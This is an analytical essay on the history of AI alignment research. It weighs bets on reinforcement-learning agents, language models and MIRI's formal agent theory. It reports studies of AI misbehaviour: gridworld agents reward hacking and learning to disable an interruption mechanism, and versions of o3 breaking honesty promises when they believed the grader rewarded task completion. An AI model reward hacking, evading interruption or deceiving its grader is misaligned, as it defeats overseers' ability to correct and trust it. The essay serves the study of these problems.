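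Both results suggested that scaling known methods could bring large gains. The *Dota* result, which favoured agents, was probably the stronger evidence at the time. OpenAI had used 32 times as many GPUs for *Dota* as for GPT-1. That ratio doesn't measure how much OpenAI believed in each, because RL of this kind needs a lot of simulated play, and an outsider who inferred OpenAI's bet from its spending would have guessed wrong. Some of the same people also worked on both language models and agents. Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-1 paper, had helped to add environments to Universe, and his co-author Ilya Sutskever had worked on its first agents.

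People making bets between 2012 and 2018 could not have known what came next. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, and even then Radford (2019) described current systems as "narrow experts" and presented learning from ordinary text as a promising path. GPT-3, which could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, came in 2020. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), researchers surveyed in 2019 gave even odds of an AI-written best-seller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, possibly because of progress with transformers. (The 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, which first reported the 2016 survey, gives 2049, which would still be a shift of 15 years.) Such a large revision suggests that the promise of language models was not plain to machine-learning researchers in 2016.

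### Christiano's case for known methods

Paul Christiano argued in a November 2016 essay that prosaic AI should be the largest focus of alignment research. He put the chance that scaled-up known methods would be enough at more than 10%, which he thought was high enough to justify that focus, though he wasn't predicting that they would be.

His evidence was that over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with a lot of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how thinking works. He believed that even someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that general AI might work, could have given the same group of methods a 10–20% chance.

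He then answered the objection that nobody can do useful alignment work before knowing what the system will look like. In the worst case, a method of alignment works for only one design. If the most likely design has a 40% chance of being built, a researcher who bets on it will be right 40% of the time. Knowing the design in advance would therefore make the work at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as productive, which is a real advantage but not a reason to wait. He also expected the true advantage to be smaller, because whatever AI people built would probably share techniques with the systems of 2016.

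The possibility that advanced AI would come early strengthened the case for working on existing methods, because early AI was more likely to come from them. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much if advanced AI came within 15 years, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. If there is a 20% chance of that and an 80% chance of a later arrival, the early scenario has a weight of 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the later one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so about 70% of the value of working now lies in the less likely scenario.

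Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that prosaic AI was probably impossible to align, and that alignment would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because one has to rule out every possible approach. If aligning prosaic AI was impossible, he added, that would be well worth knowing, since the world would then have to coordinate to avoid building it. MIRI itself wasn't wholly committed to the first view. In the 2016 MIRI talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the speaker called it plausible that future general AI would have much in common with the machine learning of the day, and described a new MIRI project based on that assumption.

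Christiano's essay is especially useful for separating the first two uncertainties. He took deep learning more seriously than most, yet he thought superhuman prosaic AI would most likely come from RL, because other methods would need new ideas to get past human level. So even a reader who agreed with the whole essay had a reason to work on RL agents. He was partly right about this too, since developers now use a great deal of RL to train their language models further.

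### Amodei's unpublished document

Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, held a stronger view. *What just happened*, Ngo's history of the field, reports that "around 2018" Amodei wrote a long document, which he never released, in favour of what he called the "big blob of compute" hypothesis.

Amodei described the document to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei*. By his account, it argued that clever new techniques matter very little compared with the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement as the system grows, and some care to keep the arithmetic stable. Such goals include predicting text and earning reward. The document, he said, "wasn't about the scaling of language models in particular". At the time he had also been watching robotics and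 game-playing agents. So if his memory is right, he was confident early on about the first uncertainty but had not yet settled the second.

Amodei's dates are not quite consistent. He told Patel that he had held the hypothesis since 2017, but also that GPT-1 "had just come out" when he wrote the document, which would date the document to mid-2018 at the earliest. In an earlier conversation, Patel's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that he formed the view gradually between 2014 and 2017, beginning with speech recognition, where results kept improving as he added layers and data. GPT-1 then convinced him about language. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, he said that the group recognized scaling in 2019 and 2020.

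These accounts could all be true if a general hunch came first and precise measurements on language models came later. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doubts that Amodei has rewritten the story. But Amodei is recalling a forecast that came true, and Fischhoff and Beyth's students tended to remember such forecasts as more confident than they were. He also runs a company built on the idea. Ngo's report is evidence that the document exists, but Ngo was also looking back from 2026. Publishing the document with its original date would settle most of these doubts.

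Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he considered scaling "a 50/50 thing", and that most people would have given it far lower odds. In the earlier interview, he said he had wondered in 2020 whether adding RL would be more efficient than making the models bigger.

Selection bias also affects accounts of who foresaw the rise of language models. Thousands of researchers had hunches about the future of AI in 2017, and interviewers seek out those whose hunches came true. They rarely ask people who were equally sure about simulated worlds or brain-inspired designs about their predictions. The fact that somebody foresaw the rise of language models shows that the idea was available, but not that others were careless to give it less weight.

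Early believers were few. Ngo also recalls in *What just happened* that Jan Leike gave a talk to DeepMind's safety team in 2019, arguing on similar grounds that advanced AI was about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody else at the company was sympathetic to this view, even after GPT-1, apart from Shane Legg, one of its founders.

### What a well-informed person could have believed

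No document of the period gives probabilities for all three uncertainties. The ranges below are a reconstruction from the evidence above, and another careful reader might move any of them by ten percentage points or more. Each range is meant to cover the estimates a well-informed person could have defended at the time.

| Chance that… | Early 2013 | End of 2016 | Mid-2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scaled-up neural networks would be enough for advanced AI | 5–25% | 10–40% | 15–50% |
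| if so, agents trained mainly by reward would lead | 30–60% | 50–80% | 40–75% |
| if so, models trained first to predict text would lead | 3–15% | 5–20% | 10–40% |
| AI would match people at most jobs within 20 years | 10–45% | 10–45% | 10–50% |

The first row starts low because most of the approaches experts favoured in 2013 were not neural networks. Its lower end for 2016 is Christiano's 10%. Its upper end for 2018 is the 50% that Amodei, an unusually strong believer, remembers holding in 2019.

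The second and third rows assume that neural networks would be enough. They don't add up to 100% because something else could have led, such as networks that learned from video or copied human demonstrations. The probability for agents rises up to 2016 with the Atari results and AlphaGo. The probability for text rises most in 2018, but agents stay ahead because of AlphaZero and *Dota*.

For the last row, drawing a straight line between the 10% and 50% dates in each survey gives a chance of about 34% within 20 years for Müller and Bostrom's respondents and 22% for those of Grace and colleagues, who were given a stricter definition. The row's range extends below 22% and above 34% because the answers changed so much with the wording.

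Multiplying the first row by the third gives the chance both that known methods would be enough and that text predictors would lead. At the end of 2016, it was between 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05) and 8% (0.40 × 0.20). The same calculation for agents gives 5–32%. By mid-2018, the chance for text predictors had risen to 1.5–20%.

In 2016, someone who gave text predictors a 60% chance of winning would have been closer to the truth than almost everyone else, but would have had very little published evidence for so high a number. By the summer of 2018, it had become hard to argue that text predictors had no chance at all, because GPT-1 had been trained in a month on one machine and could obviously be scaled up.

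## Was research on reinforcement-learning agents a reasonable bet?

At the end of 2016, a well-informed person could have given agents trained mainly by reward a 50–80% chance of becoming the leading approach, and text predictors 5–20%, assuming that scaled-up neural networks were enough for advanced AI. Those odds favoured research on agents. But whether the bet was reasonable also depends on how useful the research would have been if agents did not lead, which varied widely between projects. Four papers from 2016 and 2017 cover most of the range.

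### Four papers and the AI they had in mind

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues wanted to turn speculation about extreme scenarios into problems that machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on. They illustrated five such problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster (a side effect). If its reward depends on seeing no mess, it might close its eyes (reward hacking). Nobody has time to check all its work in detail, so it has to learn from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible (scalable oversight). It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits that work in an office could be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

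"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports no experiments. It lists problems, explains what causes each one, and suggests tests and remedies. Amodei and colleagues gave the growing promise of RL as their first reason for expecting these problems to matter more, followed by more complex environments and more autonomous systems. They discussed only RL agents and systems that learn from labelled examples, but said that other kinds of AI were possible and would probably have similar problems. One of their examples of distributional shift was a language model that confidently produces offensive text.

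Cooperative inverse RL, from the same month, is a mathematical definition of the alignment problem. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from ordinary inverse RL, in which a robot watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. They saw two flaws in it. A robot that adopts a person's goals as its own will try to get itself a coffee in the morning, when it should be getting one for the person. And an expert who works as efficiently as possible isn't teaching. Their remedy is a game in which a human and a robot both receive the reward

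R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, so the robot has to find out.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot can play optimally by tracking only the state and its current beliefs about θ, which makes the game exponentially easier to solve than most games of its kind. They also proved that acting like an expert is generally not the best way to teach the robot.

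One of their examples shows why. A person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose the person knows that θ is 0.52, while the robot at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A person who ignores the robot makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot infers that θ is above 0.5, estimates it at 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person makes one of each instead, worth 1, a robot that expects to be taught can infer that the two kinds are about equally valuable. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's.

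This theory assumes a robot that holds explicit probabilities about θ and can plan with them, but it doesn't depend on how the robot learned to see or move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that even their simplified version might be very hard to solve. Two years later, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) cut the difficulty by another exponential factor, which let them handle larger problems. They also dropped the assumption that the human was perfectly rational.

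Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked on goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a reward or demonstrate. A backflip by a one-legged simulated robot is an example. Their method runs three processes at once. An agent acts, and an ordinary RL algorithm improves it. People watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and say which they prefer. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the agent's reward. If the predictor gives the two clips total rewards of r₁ and r₂, it estimates the chance that a person will prefer the first as

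exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary RL on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent beat ordinary RL at *Enduro*, a racing game where people gave it credit for any progress towards passing other cars, but it never got past the first level of *Q\*bert*. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

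In one test, a program with access to the true reward gave feedback in place of the human judges. When it gave all its feedback at the start, the predictor captured only part of the true reward, and the agent optimized for that part. In *Pong*, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endless rallies. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. They had RL agents in mind throughout, and hoped the method would eventually let powerful ones serve complex human values.

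Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test worlds, none larger than ten squares by ten, for eight safety problems. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance score that measures what the designers want. In four of the problems, the reward and the score differ. The other four, such as coping with a change of surroundings, are difficult even though the reward is right. Leike and colleagues suggested giving priority to problems with a faulty reward, because an agent has no incentive to correct its own reward, whereas becoming more robust usually earns it more reward.

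In one world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step. The direct route takes eight steps, according to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses this world, so the agent scores 42 if it isn't interrupted. But there is a 50% chance that an interruption will hold it in place until step 100, for a total of −100. The direct route therefore averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29 points. A twelve-step detour lets the agent press a button that disables the interruption, which guarantees 38 points. The designers want the agent to leave the button alone, but pressing it raises the average score by 67 points.

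Leike and colleagues tested two standard algorithms. Rainbow, a descendant of DeepMind's Atari program, estimates the future reward of each action. A2C mainly adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. Both earned high rewards while doing badly on the hidden score in four worlds. They took a forbidden shortcut when a supervisor was absent, moved back and forth on one square instead of finishing a boat race, and pushed a box into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. In the fourth, a garden where the reward depended on how many tomatoes looked watered, they put a bucket over their heads, which made every tomato look watered. After training beside a lake of lava, they also did very badly when the shoreline moved by one square.

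The worlds were deliberately simple, but Leike and colleagues chose the problems with artificial general intelligence in mind. They argued that developing powerful RL agents called for a set of safety tests.

### How much depended on learning from scratch

All three of the papers that trained or planned for an agent assumed something about how it worked, but the assumptions weren't equally restrictive.

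| Work | Reliance on agents trained from scratch by reward | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | High: the experiments tested what such agents learn | A benchmark for RL, which researchers have recently adapted for language models |
| Five concrete problems | Mixed: high for safe exploration, lower for the rest | The categories remain in use |
| Learning from comparisons | Low: people only need to be able to compare two results | Became a standard way to train language models |
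| Cooperative inverse RL | Low, but the robot must plan with explicit beliefs | Influential as a framework, much less so as a training method |

Learning from comparisons carried over because its formula doesn't refer to robots or video clips, so developers could replace the two clips with two answers to a question and keep the rest. The idea also came partly from the other work. Amodei and colleagues had already suggested training a model to predict reward from limited feedback and trying this on Atari games, and Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both papers. Christiano and colleagues described their method as a special case of cooperative inverse RL in which the human can act only by stating preferences.

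Some of the five problems have stayed more relevant than others. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses all five to introduce AI safety, alongside a broader list from 2022 that adds topics such as monitoring. Reward hacking and oversight apply to any system that learns from an imperfect measure of success. Safe exploration changed more, because an agent that starts with no knowledge can learn that electrical sockets are dangerous only by trying them, whereas a language model can learn this from text.

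Amodei and colleagues came close to making this point when they asked whether someone who wants to learn about tigers should buy a tiger or a book about tigers. They were arguing that a little prior knowledge makes exploration safer, and their proposed remedies included simulators and human demonstrations, so it would be hindsight bias to read the remark as a forecast of language models.

Cooperative inverse RL shows that an idea may not be widely used even if it doesn't depend on one training method. It would have suited any robot that could plan with explicit beliefs about human goals, but large neural networks don't come with such beliefs in a form a planner can use.

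### Did the field misread reinforcement learning?

The alignment researcher Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that the field made a more basic mistake by assuming that training by reward produces an agent whose goal is reward. He criticises Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), among other work. Bostrom described an RL agent as having a fixed goal of maximising future reward, and expected that an agent that understood the world well enough would try to take control of the reward signal (wireheading).

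Turner's case rests on what the training does to the network. In REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, the network's weights w change after an action by

Δw = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. R is the reward, b is a baseline such as the usual reward, and α sets the speed of learning. If the usual reward is 3, an action that earns 5 becomes more likely. If it earns 7 instead, the weights change twice as much, and if it earns 1, the action becomes less likely.

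Reward is a multiplier that determines how strongly each experience changes the network. Training reinforces whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation need not involve any idea of reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) illustrates this with the racing boat that went in circles for points. The boat was reward hacking, because it earned reward in a way its designers didn't intend, but it wasn't reward seeking, because it had no concept of what was rewarding it.

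In the online discussion of Turner's argument, several people replied that he had the wrong algorithms in mind. Bostrom's book describes methods that gradually build an evaluation function, such as a backgammon program that learns to score positions. The most celebrated systems of the mid-2010s were similar. DeepMind's Atari program chose moves by their estimated points, and AlphaGo searched possible continuations for moves likely to win. These systems do contain a part that chooses actions for high reward, or for a high learned estimate of it, and many people expected advanced AI to work the same way.

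One participant, who was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley from 2017 to 2021, agreed that the expectation had been wrong, since developers now train the leading language models with relatives of REINFORCE, but thought it was very understandable at the time. The participant also denied that people had been unaware of the multiplier view. Someone had explained it to the participant with a picture in 2016 or 2017, and most of the center's doctoral students had written RL algorithms themselves. Turner replied that being able to explain the mathematics when asked is different from using it when reasoning about future AI.

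They also disagreed about AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. One critic argued that the program as a whole aims at reward, because deeper search corrects more of its network's errors and it will sacrifice pieces whenever that makes winning more likely. Turner replied that the search relies mostly on the network's learned estimates, so the system may be pursuing things that correlated with reward in the past. Both descriptions fit the program's design, and the disagreement is mainly about how much of its skill comes from the search.

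### What a critic could have said at the time

Much of Turner's criticism could have been made in 2016. Williams's algorithm was 24 years old, and Christiano and colleagues used later methods from the same family in all their experiments. A critic could have pointed out that training an agent for high reward need not produce an agent that aims at reward, and that training won't necessarily find the best strategy imaginable.

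This would have improved some passages in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a learning system "would like to find" any way of exploiting its reward function, though it may have no such aim. They also wrote that an agent won't be inclined to stop once it finds an easy way to hack its reward. That is true of the boat, but the multiplier view explains it more simply. Every circle earns more reward, which reinforces circling.

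The criticism is much weaker against the experiments, because Leike and colleagues measured what their agents did. An agent that puts a bucket over its head has failed to water the tomatoes, whatever its goal is. They also distinguished between RL algorithms, choosing A2C and Rainbow partly because the two learn differently, and the difference affected safety. A2C, the closer relative of REINFORCE, learned to disable its off switch, while Rainbow ignored the interruptions, as earlier theory had predicted. In another test environment, an agent could drink whisky for a small reward but would then act at random most of the time. Rainbow drank it, but a version with a different learning rule learned to walk past. So at least some researchers in the field were studying which algorithms produce which behaviour.

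After AlphaGo, it was sensible to guess that the leading systems would be planners that search for reward. Critics in 2016 could not have known that they would instead be language models trained further with descendants of REINFORCE. Blaming people for not analysing that combination would judge them by the outcome.

### The same work seen from 2021 and from 2026

Someone reviewing this research in 2021 would have judged it against GPT-3, a text predictor with no off switch to disable and no supervisor to evade. Learning from comparisons had begun to help with language models, but the gridworlds seemed to belong to a related field. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the gridworlds as a benchmark alongside tasks in which simulated robots have to avoid unsafe areas.

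Some people in alignment were harsher. In an online discussion from around 2022, one said that five years of experimental alignment research had produced a lot of progress in AI capabilities and approximately none in alignment. Another participant defended such work in general, arguing that the first steps towards a useful technology often look boring. On this view, a paper can be valuable even if readers learn little from it, because the people who wrote it have built tools and skills that later work needs.

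By 2026, developers were training language models heavily by RL, often on tasks such as programming where software grades the result. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used invented documents to change what versions of OpenAI's o3 believed about their grader. A version from late in an RL run without safety training broke a promise to be honest 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during RL, so researchers can test competing explanations of such changes.

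The o3 results make the old worry about reward-directed agents look more plausible than it did in 2021. They don't refute Turner's point about the mechanism, because even if a network can learn to represent its grader, RL need not always produce that result. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it.

The starting point also matters more than it did for the agents of 2017, which began as random networks. A language model enters RL with traits it acquired from text, and Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how those traits affect what RL amplifies. *Physics of RL* describes another toy model, in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough.

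Researchers now also use the gridworlds to test language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives language models a text version of each grid and a list of possible actions, without telling them the goal, the reward or what counts as safe. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* tests agents on five of the original worlds and on five realistic counterparts, including a database migration and a compliance review.

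A reviewer in 2021 would probably have rated this research lower than a reviewer would today, and the rating could change again. But the evidence available in 2016 has stayed the same, so neither RL's apparent decline in 2021 nor its later return changes how reasonable the original choice was.

### The verdict on the evidence of 2016 and 2017

A rough calculation shows how strong the case for agents was. Take the end-of-2016 estimates least favourable to them, with a 50% chance that agents would lead and 20% for text predictors. Suppose that research on agents would be worth 1 if agents led and nothing if text predictors did. Suppose also that research on text predictors would be worth 1 if text predictors led, and some fraction f of that if agents did. Research on agents is then the better choice as long as

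0.5 > 0.2 + 0.5f

which means as long as f is below 0.6. In other words, research on text predictors would have had to keep more than 60% of its value in a world led by agents. The calculation leaves out how many people were already working on each, which matters for dividing up a whole field's effort. But it is too harsh on agents in another way, because a reader of the 2017 paper on comparisons could see that the method might work on other systems.

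Agents were also easier to experiment on than language models. In 2016, researchers could already watch an agent exploit a faulty reward in a boat-racing game. No language model of the time could follow a range of written instructions, so experimenters had little to align.

Judged on its own, learning from comparisons was an excellent choice. It addressed a problem that any powerful system was likely to have, and the experiments needed few resources and had results that were easy to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was also a good choice, since most of the problems it listed didn't depend on RL becoming the leading approach to AI. Cooperative inverse RL was a reasonable project for a small group. It gave a precise reason to expect that people would teach rather than just demonstrate, though anyone who expected large neural networks to become the leading approach could have objected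 that it was unclear how to build the kind of robot it described from such a network.

The gridworlds were the weakest of the four, even leaving language models aside, because the agents in the worlds with a faulty reward had no way to learn what the designers wanted. Their failure was almost certain, and Leike and colleagues said it was to be expected. A more informative test would have given the agents some evidence about the hidden score, for example through human feedback. The team discussed feedback as a likely remedy but left reward learning out of the test worlds because it was harder to specify in a grid. Still, the worlds were easy to build, and they turned vague worries into behaviour that anyone could reproduce.

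Studying RL agents in 2016 or 2017 was a good bet, even though some of the reasoning about the goals such agents would have was careless. The case weakened in June 2018, when GPT-1 gave researchers a specific reason to try the same methods on text. Working only on toy agents for years after that needs further justification, such as a particular question that researchers could not yet study with language models.

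## What was the case for formal agent theory, and what became of it?

Researchers who studied RL agents in 2016 could build one and watch it go wrong. The theorists at MIRI worried about machines much smarter than people, which nobody knew how to build, so they looked for problems that would arise no matter how those machines worked.

### Problems that a bigger computer wouldn't solve

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out MIRI's first technical agenda in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone could not show that a system smarter than its designers was safe, because a powerful search can succeed in ways nobody thought to test. In a 2002 experiment, for example, an evolutionary search program had to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The circuit it produced instead used the tracks on its board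 as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed that trick.

Designers therefore need to know exactly what problem they want a system to solve and why they should expect it to succeed. They can't explain why a system works until someone has designed it, but Soares and Fallenstein thought work on defining the problem could start at once.

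Supporters of formal agent theory used computer chess as their example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and a chess move does not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly in principle, by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. No computer can do this in practice because there are far too many lines, but practical programs search part of the same tree of moves. Without the idea of the full tree, it would be hard to say what their shortcuts approximate.

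In *MIRI's Approach*, a July 2015 post by Soares, MIRI turned this into a rule for choosing problems, which was to ask what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. One example is a programmer with a computer the size of Jupiter whose one goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Researchers already knew how to use unlimited computing power to maximise a score. A program that does this treats every possible short program as a guess about what is producing its observations, discards the guesses that don't fit, and picks the actions that the remaining ones predict will score highest.

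This doesn't work for diamond, because each guess only predicts what the machine will observe next. Nothing inside the guess is labelled "carbon atom", so the machine can't check how much diamond a plan would produce. A supervisor could award points for diamond, but then the best plan might be to seize control of the points. The goal also has to keep its meaning when the machine's model of the world changes. If the machine starts with a model of atoms and then discovers protons and electrons, it has to identify diamond again in the new model.

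MIRI also worried that a clear ideal could still be wrong. Soares and Fallenstein's example was the prisoner's dilemma played against an exact copy of oneself. Suppose two players get $3 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and the other player nothing. Standard causal reasoning treats the other player's choice as fixed. Defecting then pays $2 more if the other cooperates and $1 more if the other defects, so the reasoner defects. But the copy reasons the same way, so both get $1 when they could have had $3. A faster computer would only reach the same answer sooner, and a practical system that approximated this reasoning well would make the same mistake. Soares and Fallenstein thought causal reasoning might be good enough to build smarter-than-human AI, so developers might never be forced to fix it.

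MIRI also narrowed the list to problems that few other people were studying and that nobody could safely leave to an AI. At the time of the 2015 post, its research team had only three people.

### Logical induction

In *New paper* (July 2016), MIRI promised news of "a major breakthrough in logical uncertainty". A reasoner has logical uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but that it has not had time to work out, such as the 87,653rd digit of π.

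Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about a mathematical fact, such as whether a digit of pi that no one has computed is a 7. The theory requires a statement to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from basic arithmetic, so a perfect reasoner would have to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real reasoners can't be that sure before doing the calculation, and neither can a machine that has to predict what a program will do before running it.

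*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treated probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 50 cents means the reasoner gives the statement a 50% chance of being true and will buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems, which settles more and more of the bets.

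Suppose the reasoner sets a price of 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if a particular uncomputed digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who sells one share on each of ten digits takes in $3 and later pays out about $1. The trader can repeat this with new digits forever. If the price is 5 cents, the trader can buy ten shares for 50 cents and collect about $1. As long as nobody has a quick way to predict the digits, the price must settle at 10 cents to stop the trader from profiting this way indefinitely.

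A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no trader can exploit in this way, meaning that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. A strategy is efficient if the time needed to compute its trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. The limit on losses rules out traders who keep doubling their stake until they win.

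Many other properties follow from this condition. For instance, if a program produces only even numbers, some efficient trader will bet on that pattern, so the reasoner must learn to expect even outputs, often long before anyone could compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that meets the condition. It simulates a growing collection of traders, pools their bets, and sets each day's prices so that the pool can gain almost nothing, whichever statements turn out to be true.

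*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, emphasised that a logical inductor comes to trust its own reasoning. This is relevant to another problem in the 2014 agenda, how a machine could trust a smarter successor. Simple attempts to make a logical system prove its own soundness lead to contradictions, and logical inductors avoid the standard paradoxes. However, it is easier for a reasoner to trust its own later beliefs than to trust a different machine.

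The condition allows a reasoner to be wrong for a very long time, because it forbids only unlimited profits. A reasoner still qualifies if its bad prices on the first million digits let a trader make $200,000 and no more. The algorithm also uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and never offered it as a component for a real AI, but it was a success as mathematics.

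### How the theory could have paid off

In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) sorted supporters' answers to what the algorithm was for, given that MIRI didn't expect anyone to run it. They found that some supporters had given several answers or left it unclear which they meant. The table uses three of the paper's categories and adds a fourth, which is that the work could change which kind of AI comes first.

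| How the theory could help | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| Engineers build a safe system directly from it | Such a system is possible, and arrives before systems that nobody understands |
| It predicts how any advanced AI will behave | One theory covers every design, including trained neural networks |
| It gives designers clearer concepts | The concepts fit whatever design wins, and reach its builders in time |
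| It changes which kind of AI comes first | Developers are able and willing to choose a design they understand |

Direct use of the theory relied most heavily on a forecast of which AI architecture would win. Engineers can apply a theory of ideal reasoning to a system they assemble from parts they understand. In a large neural network, the reasoning develops during training, so there is no obvious place to apply the theory. Abram Demski of MIRI expected that people would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, but this would help only if they could do it in time.

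Using the theory for prediction did not require forecasting which approach would win, but the theory had to be far more general. Rice and Manheim compared the two aims to the difference between "there exists" and "for all" in logic, since a builder needs one system that the theory explains and a forecaster needs the theory to explain every system. They found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, but John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had done so. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds no new laws about particles but lets people predict things that nobody could calculate particle by particle.

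MIRI's main argument was that the work would make concepts clearer, which it called "deconfusion". In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares compared this to how mathematicians clarified infinity. In 1700 even the best of them became confused when they tried to subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, whereas a student today can learn the ideas that resolve the puzzle. MIRI wrote that the point of agent foundations was not to produce solutions that would directly show anyone how to build aligned AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2016. He expected the techniques that mattered to have very simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and thought the complicated parts would not carry over to real systems.

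Researchers could work on clearer concepts of agency without knowing which architecture would lead to advanced AI. That was attractive in 2013, when a well-informed person could have put the chance that scaled-up neural networks would be enough for advanced AI at only 5–25%. But the concepts still had to be useful for whatever systems were eventually built. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected that a rough theory supports one step of reasoning but breaks down when people build further steps on it. Suppose a clearer idea of agency has a 50% chance of yielding a correct claim about a real system, that claim has a 50% chance of suggesting a better design, and developers have a 50% chance of adopting it. The whole chain then has a one-in-eight chance of working.

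If MIRI could have changed which AI came first, forecasting it would have mattered less. Its 2018 plans included a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their weights to reduce error. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable but easier to understand and align. It wasn't trying to match existing methods on speed or ease of use, so developers would have needed a strong reason to switch.

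Wei Dai, who did early work on decision theory, says that MIRI once planned to build a self-improving AI itself, with a small team. He relies on plans from around 2013 and on what a former researcher later told him about recruitment, and others dispute how well this describes MIRI's strategy. If he is right, part of the bet was that a small group could build such an AI before anyone else, a much bolder assumption than any in the theory.

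### An argument about neural networks in 2015

In a 2015 post, MIRI claimed that solutions to its research problems would help with AI systems "regardless of their architecture". Jacob, a commenter who knew machine learning well, disagreed. He argued that modern AI resembles computer graphics, where engineers combine many approximations and judge them by experiment, and exact theory rarely helps. He thought researchers should test safety on populations of weak, childlike AIs and keep checking as they grew. He also warned that assuming unlimited computing power might lead researchers to focus on the wrong problems.

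Another commenter applied that warning to the diamond example, arguing that a machine with limited resources would never have a single true model of the world. It would switch between rough and detailed models as needed, so the problem would be to keep "carbon" matched up between them. Anyone building general AI would have to solve that problem anyway, probably by experiment.

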